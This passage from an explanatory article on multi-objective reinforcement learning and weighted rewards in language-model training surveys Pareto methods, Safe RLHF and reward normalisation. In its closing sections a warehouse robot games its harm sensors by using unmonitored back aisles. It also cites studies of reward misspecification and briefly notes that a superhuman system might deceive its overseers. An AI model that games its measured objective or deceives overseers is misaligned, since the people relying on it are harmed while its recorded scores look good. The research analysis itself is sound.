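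The result depends on how a task is defined. If the task is to follow one deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists, because the designer can reward the agent for each action the policy prescribes. But the designer must already know the policy. Skalse and Abate instead define a task as a ranking of all policies. They argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

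Under this definition, if any single Markovian reward reproduces a ranking based on several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No single Markovian reward can reproduce strict priority orders, limits on one objective or scores based on the worst objective, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

No single reward can reproduce the Chebyshev score's ranking. The score ranks a mixture that is fast on four shifts in nine and slow on the rest above both always fast and always slow, but under any single reward a mixture can at best tie with the better of its parts.

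Skalse and Abate find similar limits for two other kinds of task. The first is avoiding risk, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. With the discount rates designers normally use, no Markovian reward can turn an agent's total return into any of the standard risk-averse scores. The second kind depends on what the agent could do, as in the instruction that it should always be able to return to its starting state. A designer who fully knows an environment can write a reward for this instruction there, but no single reward works in every environment. To prevent irreversible side effects, designers often need instructions of this kind.

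These tasks are still learnable. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a score changes smoothly with the expected returns, an algorithm could directly adjust the policy in the direction that improves the score. A smoothed version of the worst-objective score would meet this condition.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Researchers disagreed in 2021 about how much such limits matter. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has hidden and social intelligence to keep others from stealing them. They also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In their view, methods for special cases such as multiple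 objectives usually don't generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards also works with one, but the reverse isn't true. They point to the outcomes that weighted sums miss and to the strict orders that no single number can represent. They also argue that animals have no fixed exchange rate between their needs, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

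The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, from the older reward hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals. A warehouse robot might become equally good at recognising shelves and planning routes whichever of the three policies its reward selects. So the missing compromise is weak evidence against Silver and colleagues' account of intelligence, but much stronger evidence against relying on weighted combinations to specify what a designer wants.

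Even on that question, a single reward can do more than a weighted sum. Silver and colleagues let the environment's output, including the reward, depend on the whole history. The warehouse owner could wait until the end of each shift and reward the robot with that shift's Chebyshev score, a single number that selects careful driving. This reward is Markovian only if the state records the shift so far, which is the same memory that Peng and colleagues add. A single reward still cannot express strict orders or non-linear scores of average outcomes.

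Silver and colleagues also suggest that many different rewards could produce similar abilities. Their example is an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which might learn to navigate, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent AI that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. If abilities depend little on the reward, a capable agent could have almost any goal, so the choice of reward matters more for safety.

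Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument is that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change. This matters because people disagree about values, change their minds and can't be expected to specify the right trade-off at the first attempt. Such an agent can also report which trade-off it made when something goes wrong. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee human control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

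### Computing many policies and choosing afterwards

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system computes a set of policies, and someone selects one, observes the results and revises the choice. The warehouse owner could look at (12, 10), (6, 4) and (4, 0) and pick careful driving without expressing that preference as a weight.

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé published in 2014, is one way to compute such a set. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, the estimated return from taking it. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of possible returns. Suppose that entering an aisle brings one delivery and no harm, and that the best ways to continue from there bring (11, 10), (5, 4) and (3, 0). The method works as follows:

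1. It adds the immediate reward to each continuation, which gives (12, 10), (6, 4) and (4, 0).
2. It pools these with the sets for the other aisles.
3. It discards every return that another one dominates. A return of (5, 6) from a different aisle would go, because (6, 4) is better on both terms.
4. It passes the remaining set back to the states that lead to this one.

The method keeps careful driving as an option because it discards only dominated returns and never compares weighted sums. Once a person has chosen a return, the agent takes actions whose sets contain the part of that return it has yet to receive.

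Other methods compute a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. In the warehouse, the set needs only the fast and slow policies. It serves any owner whose preferences fit a weighted sum, but it still leaves out careful driving. If the robot may choose between policies at random, the average results of mixing fast and slow fill the gap. For that case, Luo and Pappas recommend storing only the corners and edges of the front.

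*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) proves that a coverage set is also enough for some non-linear scores. Its main example is a score that sorts the objectives from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. But the result can't hold for every list of deterministic policies. Suppose safety in the warehouse is 10 minus harm, and the score gives a weight of 0.9 to the lower total and 0.1 to the other. Careful then scores 6, slow 4.6 and fast 1.2, so careful is the best policy, but the coverage set leaves it out.

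A designer can also train one neural network for all weights by including the weights in its input. Siddique and colleagues describe one such algorithm, Envelope, which samples many weights during training and learns the returns on each objective separately. The owner can then change the behaviour by adjusting the weights, without retraining. But Envelope learns a convex coverage set, so an ideal version in the warehouse would still jump from fast to slow at λ = 0.8.

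### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test of whether a method can reach trade-offs in a dent is a small game, Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and can reach ten treasures, which are worth more the farther away they are. The two objectives are to collect a valuable treasure and to take as little time as possible. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19.

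All ten treasures are Pareto-optimal, but the front is concave, so only the two ends are supported. The line between them rises by 123 over 18 steps, or about 6.8 per step. The farthest treasure has the best weighted sum if the penalty per step is less than 6.8, and the nearest does if it is more. The treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps and is below the line, which is at about 90 there.

Van Moffaert and colleagues ran Q-learning with 11 weight settings for each score. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) later repeated the comparison with standard software and added Pareto Q-learning.

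| Method | Treasures found in 2013 | Treasures found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Chebyshev score | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Pareto Q-learning | Not tested | 9 of 10 |

The weighted sum behaved as the geometry predicts in both experiments, but the Chebyshev results were much less consistent. The experiments used the same discount rate and constant in the ideal point, but differed in how the agent explored and how long it trained. Shah and Jeewa observed that their Chebyshev agents found more treasures during training and then lost them.

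The learning algorithm is probably part of the problem. It compares estimated future returns with the ideal point and keeps no record of what the agent has already collected or spent. The theorem about the Chebyshev score concerns complete outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that this algorithm will find them. Van Moffaert and colleagues also report that a single weight setting produced six different treasures, which they count as an advantage because the results depend less on the weights. This is a drawback for a designer who wants a weight to determine what the system does.

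Pareto Q-learning also settled faster, after about 60,000 steps, while the other two methods needed about 150,000. The summary measure, hypervolume, hardly reflects Pareto Q-learning's advantage. The two treasures that the weighted sum found gave 97 per cent of the true front's hypervolume, although eight of the ten trade-offs were missing.

In Shah and Jeewa's second test, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev score, the reverse of the first test. An agent moved through four rooms and collected three kinds of object, a task whose true front is unknown. With 64 weight settings for each score, the weighted sum found 12 trade-offs with a hypervolume of 71, and the Chebyshev score found nine with a hypervolume of 49. Rewards build up along the way in this task, which puts an agent without a memory at a particular disadvantage under a non-linear score. Shah and Jeewa couldn't run Pareto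 Q-learning because its tables grow too large with so many states and actions.

### What more objectives cost

Running one weight setting after another soon becomes impractical when there are many objectives, as it did for the video game character with several penalties. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two objectives and 43,758 for nine.

The front itself can grow just as fast. In the earlier example of a robot that can accept any combination of ten extra jobs, a complete method would have to store 1,024 outcomes, while a convex coverage set needs only 11. Siddique and colleagues prefer coverage sets for this reason and consider finding every Pareto-optimal policy impractical in large problems.

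*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents C-MORL, a method that combines weights with constraints. C-MORL first trains a few policies at fixed weights. It then picks the policies in the emptiest parts of the front and improves one objective at a time, while requiring each of the others to keep at least a set share of its last value. A share of 90 per cent worked slightly better than 50 or 70. The constraints let the search reach parts of the front that no weight selects.

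In the C-MORL paper's tests, C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks, by up to 35 per cent. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, three rival methods exceeded the 100-hour training limit. C-MORL's running time grows only linearly with the number of objectives, improvement steps and policies it extends. But the same number of policies covers a nine-dimensional front less densely than a two-dimensional one, because there is much more space to fill.

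Researchers are still looking for ways to fill the gaps. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes a method that identifies the largest missing regions of the front and fine-tunes the policies around them. *MO-Playground* (2026) applies large-scale parallel training to robotics, where the main difficulty is approximating the front in fine detail. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies should handle new tasks and circumstances as well as new preferences. For example, a robot might move quickly when it has plenty of energy and more carefully when its battery is low.

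Finding a compromise doesn't help if the final selection rule can't pick it. When a user states a preference, C-MORL chooses the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. Even if it had found all three warehouse policies, this rule would never return careful driving. To get that policy, the owner would have to look at the list of outcomes or state a limit on harm.

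## What happens when language models are trained on several rewards?

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually combine them in a weighted sum, as in the warehouse example. They also subtract a term that the warehouse score lacked, and this term changes which trade-offs the weights can reach.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer by how much people would like it. A developer might use one reward model for helpfulness, another for harmlessness and a simple program that checks the format. The developer takes a weighted sum of these scores and subtracts β times the language model's divergence from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The language model then learns to give answers that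 make the result high.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's behavior differs from the reference model's, and it is zero if the two behave identically. To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the trained model's answers. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for how much of the original model's general ability remains after training.

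### A formula for the best policy

For a given prompt, write S(y) for the weighted total of answer y's rewards, π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives that answer, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. Training maximises

Σ π(y) S(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the weighted rewards divided by β:

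π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( S(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get S(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and no other policy ties with it.

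Suppose a user asks how to unblock a drain with the chemicals under their sink. The model can give full instructions that include a dangerous mixture, give partial instructions with a warning, or refuse and suggest a plumber. Let these answers have the same scores as the three warehouse policies, so their helpfulness is 12, 6 and 4 and their harm is 10, 4 and 0. The reference model gives them 20, 50 and 30 per cent of the time, and β is 2.

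With the harm weight λ set to 0.8, the full answer scores 12 − 8 = 4. Multiplying its reference probability, 0.2, by exp(4/2) gives 1.48. The same calculation gives 2.03 for the partial answer and 2.22 for the refusal. Dividing each result by their sum, 5.72, gives the probabilities in the second row.

| λ | Full | Partial | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
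| 0.6 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 35% | 39% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 13% | 33% | 54% | 5.7 | 2.6 |

The model's probabilities change smoothly with the weight λ. As λ rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the model's average harm falls from 4.08 to 3.92, whereas the warehouse robot's harm fell from ten points to none over the same range.

### Which trade-offs can the weights reach?

For an ideal learner, the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off between two objectives: helpfulness minus β times the divergence, and harm. If a model blends two policies by averaging their answer probabilities, its helpfulness and harm are the averages of theirs, and its divergence is at most the average. The blend therefore does at least as well as the average on both objectives. As the section on reachability explains, this makes every Pareto-optimal outcome best for some choice of weights, though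 one weight may have to be zero.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed SURF, give the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. If every objective includes the divergence penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights.

Unlike the deterministic warehouse robot, a language model samples its answers at random, which makes the set of average rewards convex. The divergence term in its training also removes the ties that would otherwise leave the mixture undetermined. So the claim that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a front doesn't apply to the average rewards in this regularised problem.

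A designer who wants the model to give the partial answer every time still can't get close to that with any weight. The probability of the partial answer peaks at 35 per cent, at λ = 0.8, which is lower than the 50 per cent it had under the reference model. On average, the mixture of answers at λ = 0.8 is more helpful than always giving the partial answer (6.8 against 6) and does the same harm. But about one in four users would get the dangerous instructions, and refusing other users does not help them.

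A designer who judges harm answer by answer can change the score, for example by counting helpfulness but subtracting 20 from any answer with more than five points of harm. With the same reference model and β, the model would then give the partial answer 82 per cent of the time, refuse 18 per cent of the time and give the full answer about 3 times in 10,000. Unlike the non-linear scores for robots, this score needs no extra memory in a single exchange, because the reward model receives the complete answer before scoring it.

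### What the formula leaves open

With a small β, behaviour changes almost as abruptly as in the warehouse, and the partial answer nearly disappears. If β is 0.1 instead of 2, the model gives that answer about six times in a million at λ = 0.8. A small β also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reward model. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds relative to another answer by 1.6 when β is 2, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

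The proof also assumes that the model can produce any probabilities for every prompt. A real network has a limited number of parameters and shares them between prompts, so it may not be able to represent the best policy. The blending argument also doesn't apply to averaged parameters. In SURF's summarising task, models made by merging two trained networks dominated only about a fifth as much of the graph as models trained at evenly spaced weights.

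Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward available at each level of divergence, then measured how close two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, came to it. They trained on a single reward at a time, using a model with 7 billion parameters for safety and one with 1 billion for summarising. Both algorithms stayed far below the limit, even after an extensive search over training settings. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the limit, but this takes a lot of computation because the model has to write every answer. If an algorithm doesn't reach the front when trained on one reward, it can't be relied on to reach the intended point on the front when trained on several.

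### Does a single reward flatten values?

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that current training fails in cases where values conflict, partly because optimizing a weighted sum of rewards cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto front. They conclude that such cases need separate objectives, with strict priorities or constraints wherever one value should not give way to another.

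The geometric claim that a weighted sum misses non-convex regions of the front doesn't hold for language models in general. It holds if a policy must always give the same answer to the same prompt, or if the designer judges each answer separately. It doesn't hold for average rewards under the usual objective, because the front then has no non-convex region for an ideal learner to miss. A real model might still miss part of the front, but the cause would be its training or capacity, and replacing the weighted sum wouldn't necessarily help.

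Bao and colleagues also object that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another, and the formula supports this objection. If the reward model scored the full answer's helpfulness at 20 instead of 12, the language model would give that answer 95 per cent of the time at λ = 0.8, up from 26 per cent, though the answer would be just as dangerous. A constraint on average harm would limit this increase but wouldn't rule out the dangerous answer.

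Their evidence comes from a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models. In one kind of prompt, a security expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities, and a good response might check that the expert has authorisation. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses handled the conflict, disagreement or missing information properly, and 27.2 per cent did so at least partly. The pilot supports their complaint that ordinary helpfulness and safety scores miss such failures. But it tested finished models and didn't vary their training, so it can't show that weighted sums caused the failures.

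### A moving multiplier against fixed weights

An early alternative, and still the best known for language models, is *Safe RLHF* (2023). Dai, Pan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 67 per cent for harmlessness, against 62 per cent when they gave one overall judgment.

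The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, for three rounds. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgments and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

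A more direct test compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against the starting model. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that both did worse than the multiplier.

In theory, the right fixed weight should have done just as well. At the correct multiplier, the monitoring robot had infinitely many policies tied for best, but the divergence term leaves a language model with only one. If the multiplier settles, an ideal learner trained with that final value from the start would reach the same policy. So either the seven fixed weights missed a good value, or changing the weight during training helped an imperfect algorithm. Either would be a practical advantage, but wouldn't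 show that fixed weights can't reach the trade-off. Dai and colleagues themselves object to fixed weights because developers have to adjust them by hand, and they give Meta's Llama 2 as an example.

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on a newer model, Mistral-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They also trained models on each reward alone, and another model with their own method, GAPO. The harmlessness score in the table is the average cost with its sign reversed.

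| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Safe RLHF made the model more helpful and left it about as harmful as before. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and harm had little weight in training. A constraint is supposed to work this way, and the problem was the limit itself. The trained model's average cost was −1.83, comfortably below the limit of zero, even though almost a third of its answers were harmful, because the low costs of its harmless answers offset the high costs of the harmful ones.

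Later work has tried to tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its limit on average cost, and requires the model to meet that limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions an approach that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty.

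### Combining gradients instead of rewards

GAPO works on gradients, the directions in which changing the model's parameters improves each reward fastest. An older method, MGDA, takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. Small steps along this vector improve every reward at the same rate until no direction improves them all. Li and colleagues argue that equal progress holds back a reward with more room to improve, so GAPO divides each gradient by its length before averaging. If two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, GAPO improves the reward with the longer gradient three times as fast.

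In the same experiment, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, so rescaling the gradients mainly improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues computed these scores with the reward models they used in training, which favours methods that exploit those models' errors. However, GPT-4o also preferred GAPO to Safe RLHF. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights.

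*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids computing a separate gradient for each reward, which takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters. Its method, PAMA, uses advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted average of the resulting values that is closest to zero, which is the smallest of them. It therefore reinforces an action only if the action does better than expected on every reward, which makes PAMA closer to a worst-objective score than to a weighted sum.

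He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a cheaper version of MGDA on three models.

| Model | Rewards | Result for the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive film reviews, length | Slow progress on length, little on sentiment |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Humour, length | Learned length, hardly improved humour |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Harmlessness, length | Unstable, ended with lower harmlessness |

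PAMA did better on the rewards in all three tests, but He and Maghsudi present these results as training curves at fixed weights. If a model learns to write longer answers but not funnier ones, the weight on humour may be too low for the scales of the two rewards. Longer answers are also an odd goal for an assistant, and only the largest model was trained with a safety reward.

The theoretical guarantees for both methods are weaker than they may seem. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every reward at once. Such a point may not be Pareto-optimal, and even a Pareto-optimal point may be a bad trade-off. For example, a model that refuses almost everything could be Pareto-optimal, because making it more helpful would make it less harmless.

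### Rewards on different scales

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, give two reasons for keeping rewards separate during training. First, reward models score answers on different scales, so the weights are a poor guide to how much each reward matters. Second, when rewards conflict, their gradients pull the same parameters in different directions, so the model may learn each reward less well than it could.

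Their method, PRISM, relies on the formula for the best policy. If the weights add up to one, then

π_ref(y) exp( Σ wₖrₖ(y)/β ) = Π [ π_ref(y) exp( rₖ(y)/β ) ]^wₖ.

Each bracket on the right is, up to a constant, the best policy for one reward alone. A developer can therefore train one policy per reward and choose the weights afterwards. PRISM trains a single network with a different learned prefix for each reward, plus a prefix for answers that fail on any of them. To choose each word or piece of a word, it adds the scores from the reward prefixes and subtracts those from the failure prefix. (The equation holds for complete answers. Combining scores one word at a time only approximates it, because the probabilities have to add up to one again after every word.)

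DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was trained with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. On two sets of science questions, it scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 41.4 with summed rewards. Most of this lead came from format. On the harder set, 81 per cent of answers with PRISM had the right format and 33 per cent were correct, compared with 17 and 29 per cent with summed rewards. The paper also reports that PRISM led the best rival by 8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of PRISM's averages there doesn't match the figures in its row. Recalculating it in the same way as the averages in the other rows reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

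*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, traces another problem to how GRPO normalises rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two answers in a group. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a total of 1, their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. The scores are the same if the second answer earns 2, so training reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns only one.

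GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Leaving out the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, also distinguishes the two cases. But when Liu and colleagues trained a model this way to use software tools, the model never learned the required format. With GDPO, 80.7 per cent of the model's outputs had the right format and average accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 76.3 and 30.2 per cent with GRPO.

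*BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that if developers add up rewards before normalising, the training signal depends only on each answer's weighted sum, not on which rewards produced it. But that is the purpose of a weighted sum if the designer chose the weights as exchange rates. Normalising each reward separately changes the exchange rate from prompt to prompt. Suppose both weights are 1, and one of two answers is one point more helpful but does ten points more harm. A weighted sum favours the safer answer. After separate normalisation, the gain in helpfulness and the extra harm both count as one standard step, so the two answers tie. Developers who want ten points of harm to count for more than one point therefore shouldn't normalise the rewards separately.

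*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a further distortion: rewards that tend to rise together reinforce each other in the sum. Suppose three rewards have equal weights and a variance of 1, and two of them have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is unrelated to both. The sum's covariance is 1.8 with each of the first two rewards, but only 1 with the third. A developer who adds a second harmlessness reward that largely repeats the first therefore gives harmlessness more influence without changing any of the existing weights.

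### When changing the weight does nothing

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They hoped that lowering the weight on length would make the model put correctness first. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, halving that weight changed the share of over-long answers by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The share did not rise clearly until they cut the weight to a quarter of its original value.

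Training worked better when only correct answers received the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME. Before this training, the model solved 55.4 per cent of the problems and exceeded the limit on 85.6 per cent of its attempts.

| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
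| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward is a non-linear score, but the geometry of weighted sums doesn't explain why it helped, because any length weight below 1 already ranks a long correct answer above a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that models learn the easier reward first, whatever its weight. In their training runs, correctness fell while the model learned to be brief. The conditional reward removes the incentive to be brief and wrong. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so the weight controlled length again.

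### Where a weighted sum held its own

Li and colleagues compared ordinary weighted sums with a version of GAPO that accepts preferences, using weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on helpfulness. GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They explain that a weighted sum works well when one objective has much more weight than the other, because training can concentrate on it. Both methods beat merging the parameters of two specialised models at every trade-off.

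In several of the other experiments, summed rewards came close to the newer methods or beat them.

| Test | Summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-3B, overall score | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Helpfulness and safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), Qwen2.5-3B, average score | 5.57 | 5.56 | 5.61 |
| MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.9% | Not tested |
| AMC problems, Qwen3-4B, accuracy | 85.2% | 84.3% | Not tested |

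GDPO did produce fewer over-long answers in both mathematics tests, 0.1 per cent against 0.5 and 0.7 per cent. In the science test, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the summed rewards already followed the format almost perfectly on the easier questions, so PRISM had little room to do better. The models in all these experiments had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues gave correctness and length equal weight in the two mathematics tests, and a sum with tuned weights might have done better.

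## Do these methods help when the main objective is wrong?

The methods described so far all choose among trade-offs between specified terms. If a term measures the wrong thing, or no term covers something that matters, the policy the designer wants may not be on the front the method searches.

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a fourth policy. It drives fast but keeps to the back aisles, where there are few damage sensors. It makes 12 deliveries and does 10 points of harm, but the sensors record only 1 point.

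| Policy | Deliveries | Recorded harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Back-aisle | 12 | 1 | 10 |

Training uses the recorded figures. At a weight of λ, the back-aisle policy scores 12 − λ. This beats the fast and careful policies at every positive weight, and the slow policy at every weight below 8. In the original warehouse, a weight just above 0.8 made the robot drive slowly.

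| Method, applied to recorded harm | Policy selected | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ between 0 and 8 | Back-aisle | 10 |
| Weighted sum, λ above 8 | Slow | 0 |
| Limit of four points | Back-aisle | 10 |
| Chebyshev score, equal weights | Back-aisle | 10 |
| Harm first, counted only above four points | Back-aisle | 10 |
| Harm first | Slow | 0 |

The Chebyshev score is 1 for the back-aisle policy, against 6 for careful, the previous winner.

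None of these methods can select careful driving any more, because the back-aisle policy dominates it on the recorded figures. The back-aisle policy meets every limit that the careful policy meets and makes more deliveries. It also ranks higher under every other score or ordering that favours more deliveries and less recorded harm. Pareto Q-learning, which computes the whole front, would discard the careful policy as dominated and show the owner only the back-aisle and slow policies.

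Strict priority for harm rejects the back-aisle policy only because the sensors record some of its harm. If the back aisles had no sensors, the policy would tie with the slow policy at zero recorded harm and win on deliveries. With a one-point tolerance on recorded harm, it wins even with the current sensors.

### A wrong exchange rate or a missing term

If every sensor is wrong by the same factor, the error is like a change of units, and a weight can correct it. For example, if every sensor recorded a tenth of the real harm, the designer could multiply λ by ten. The driving rewards that allowed far too many crashes are a similar case, because their penalty for a crash was too small.

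The error in the back aisles affects only one policy. Suppose careful driving makes nine deliveries, and the owner would give up one delivery to avoid one point of harm. Careful driving is then the best policy, with a real score of 5, compared with 4 for slow driving and 2 for each of the fast policies. But no weight on recorded harm selects careful driving, because the robot takes the back aisles below λ = 8 and drives slowly above it. If the owner installs sensors in the back aisles, λ = 1 selects careful driving.

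Before patching a reward, designers can compare the values recorded on each term for the policy they got and the policy they wanted. If the wanted policy is better on at least one term, a different weight, limit or score may select it. If the policy they got dominates the wanted one, they need a new term or a better measurement.

Leaving something out of the objective can do unlimited harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. It gives the exact conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The omission is harmful because resources are scarce. If a robot divides its time between delivering parcels and testing the sprinklers, and earns reward only for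 parcels, every minute spent on the sprinklers lowers its score. The paper also shows that the person can do better by updating the objective over time.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which starts from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, finds conditions under which an agent can have a catastrophic objective even if it cares about all the same attributes as people.

### What happened with nine flawed rewards

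Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested both kinds of flaw. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each flawed reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes and checked whether larger networks did worse on the true reward, the one the designer wanted.

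| Flaw | Example | Cases | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did damage in one of four cases, and the other flaws did damage in four of five. This fits the warehouse example, but nine cases is a small sample. If the five bad results had been spread at random over the nine rewards, wrong weights would have accounted for at most one of them one time in six. The count also depends on how the agents became more capable. In Riverraid, using larger networks did not lower the true reward when a term was underweighted, but longer training with the same kind of flaw eventually did.

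In the epidemic task, one flawed reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This policy is better on both terms in the reward, so any weighting of them would still favor it. The insulin reward measured only the patient's health risk. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues calculated that the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. At their prices of $1,350 a visit and $0.32 a unit, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin.

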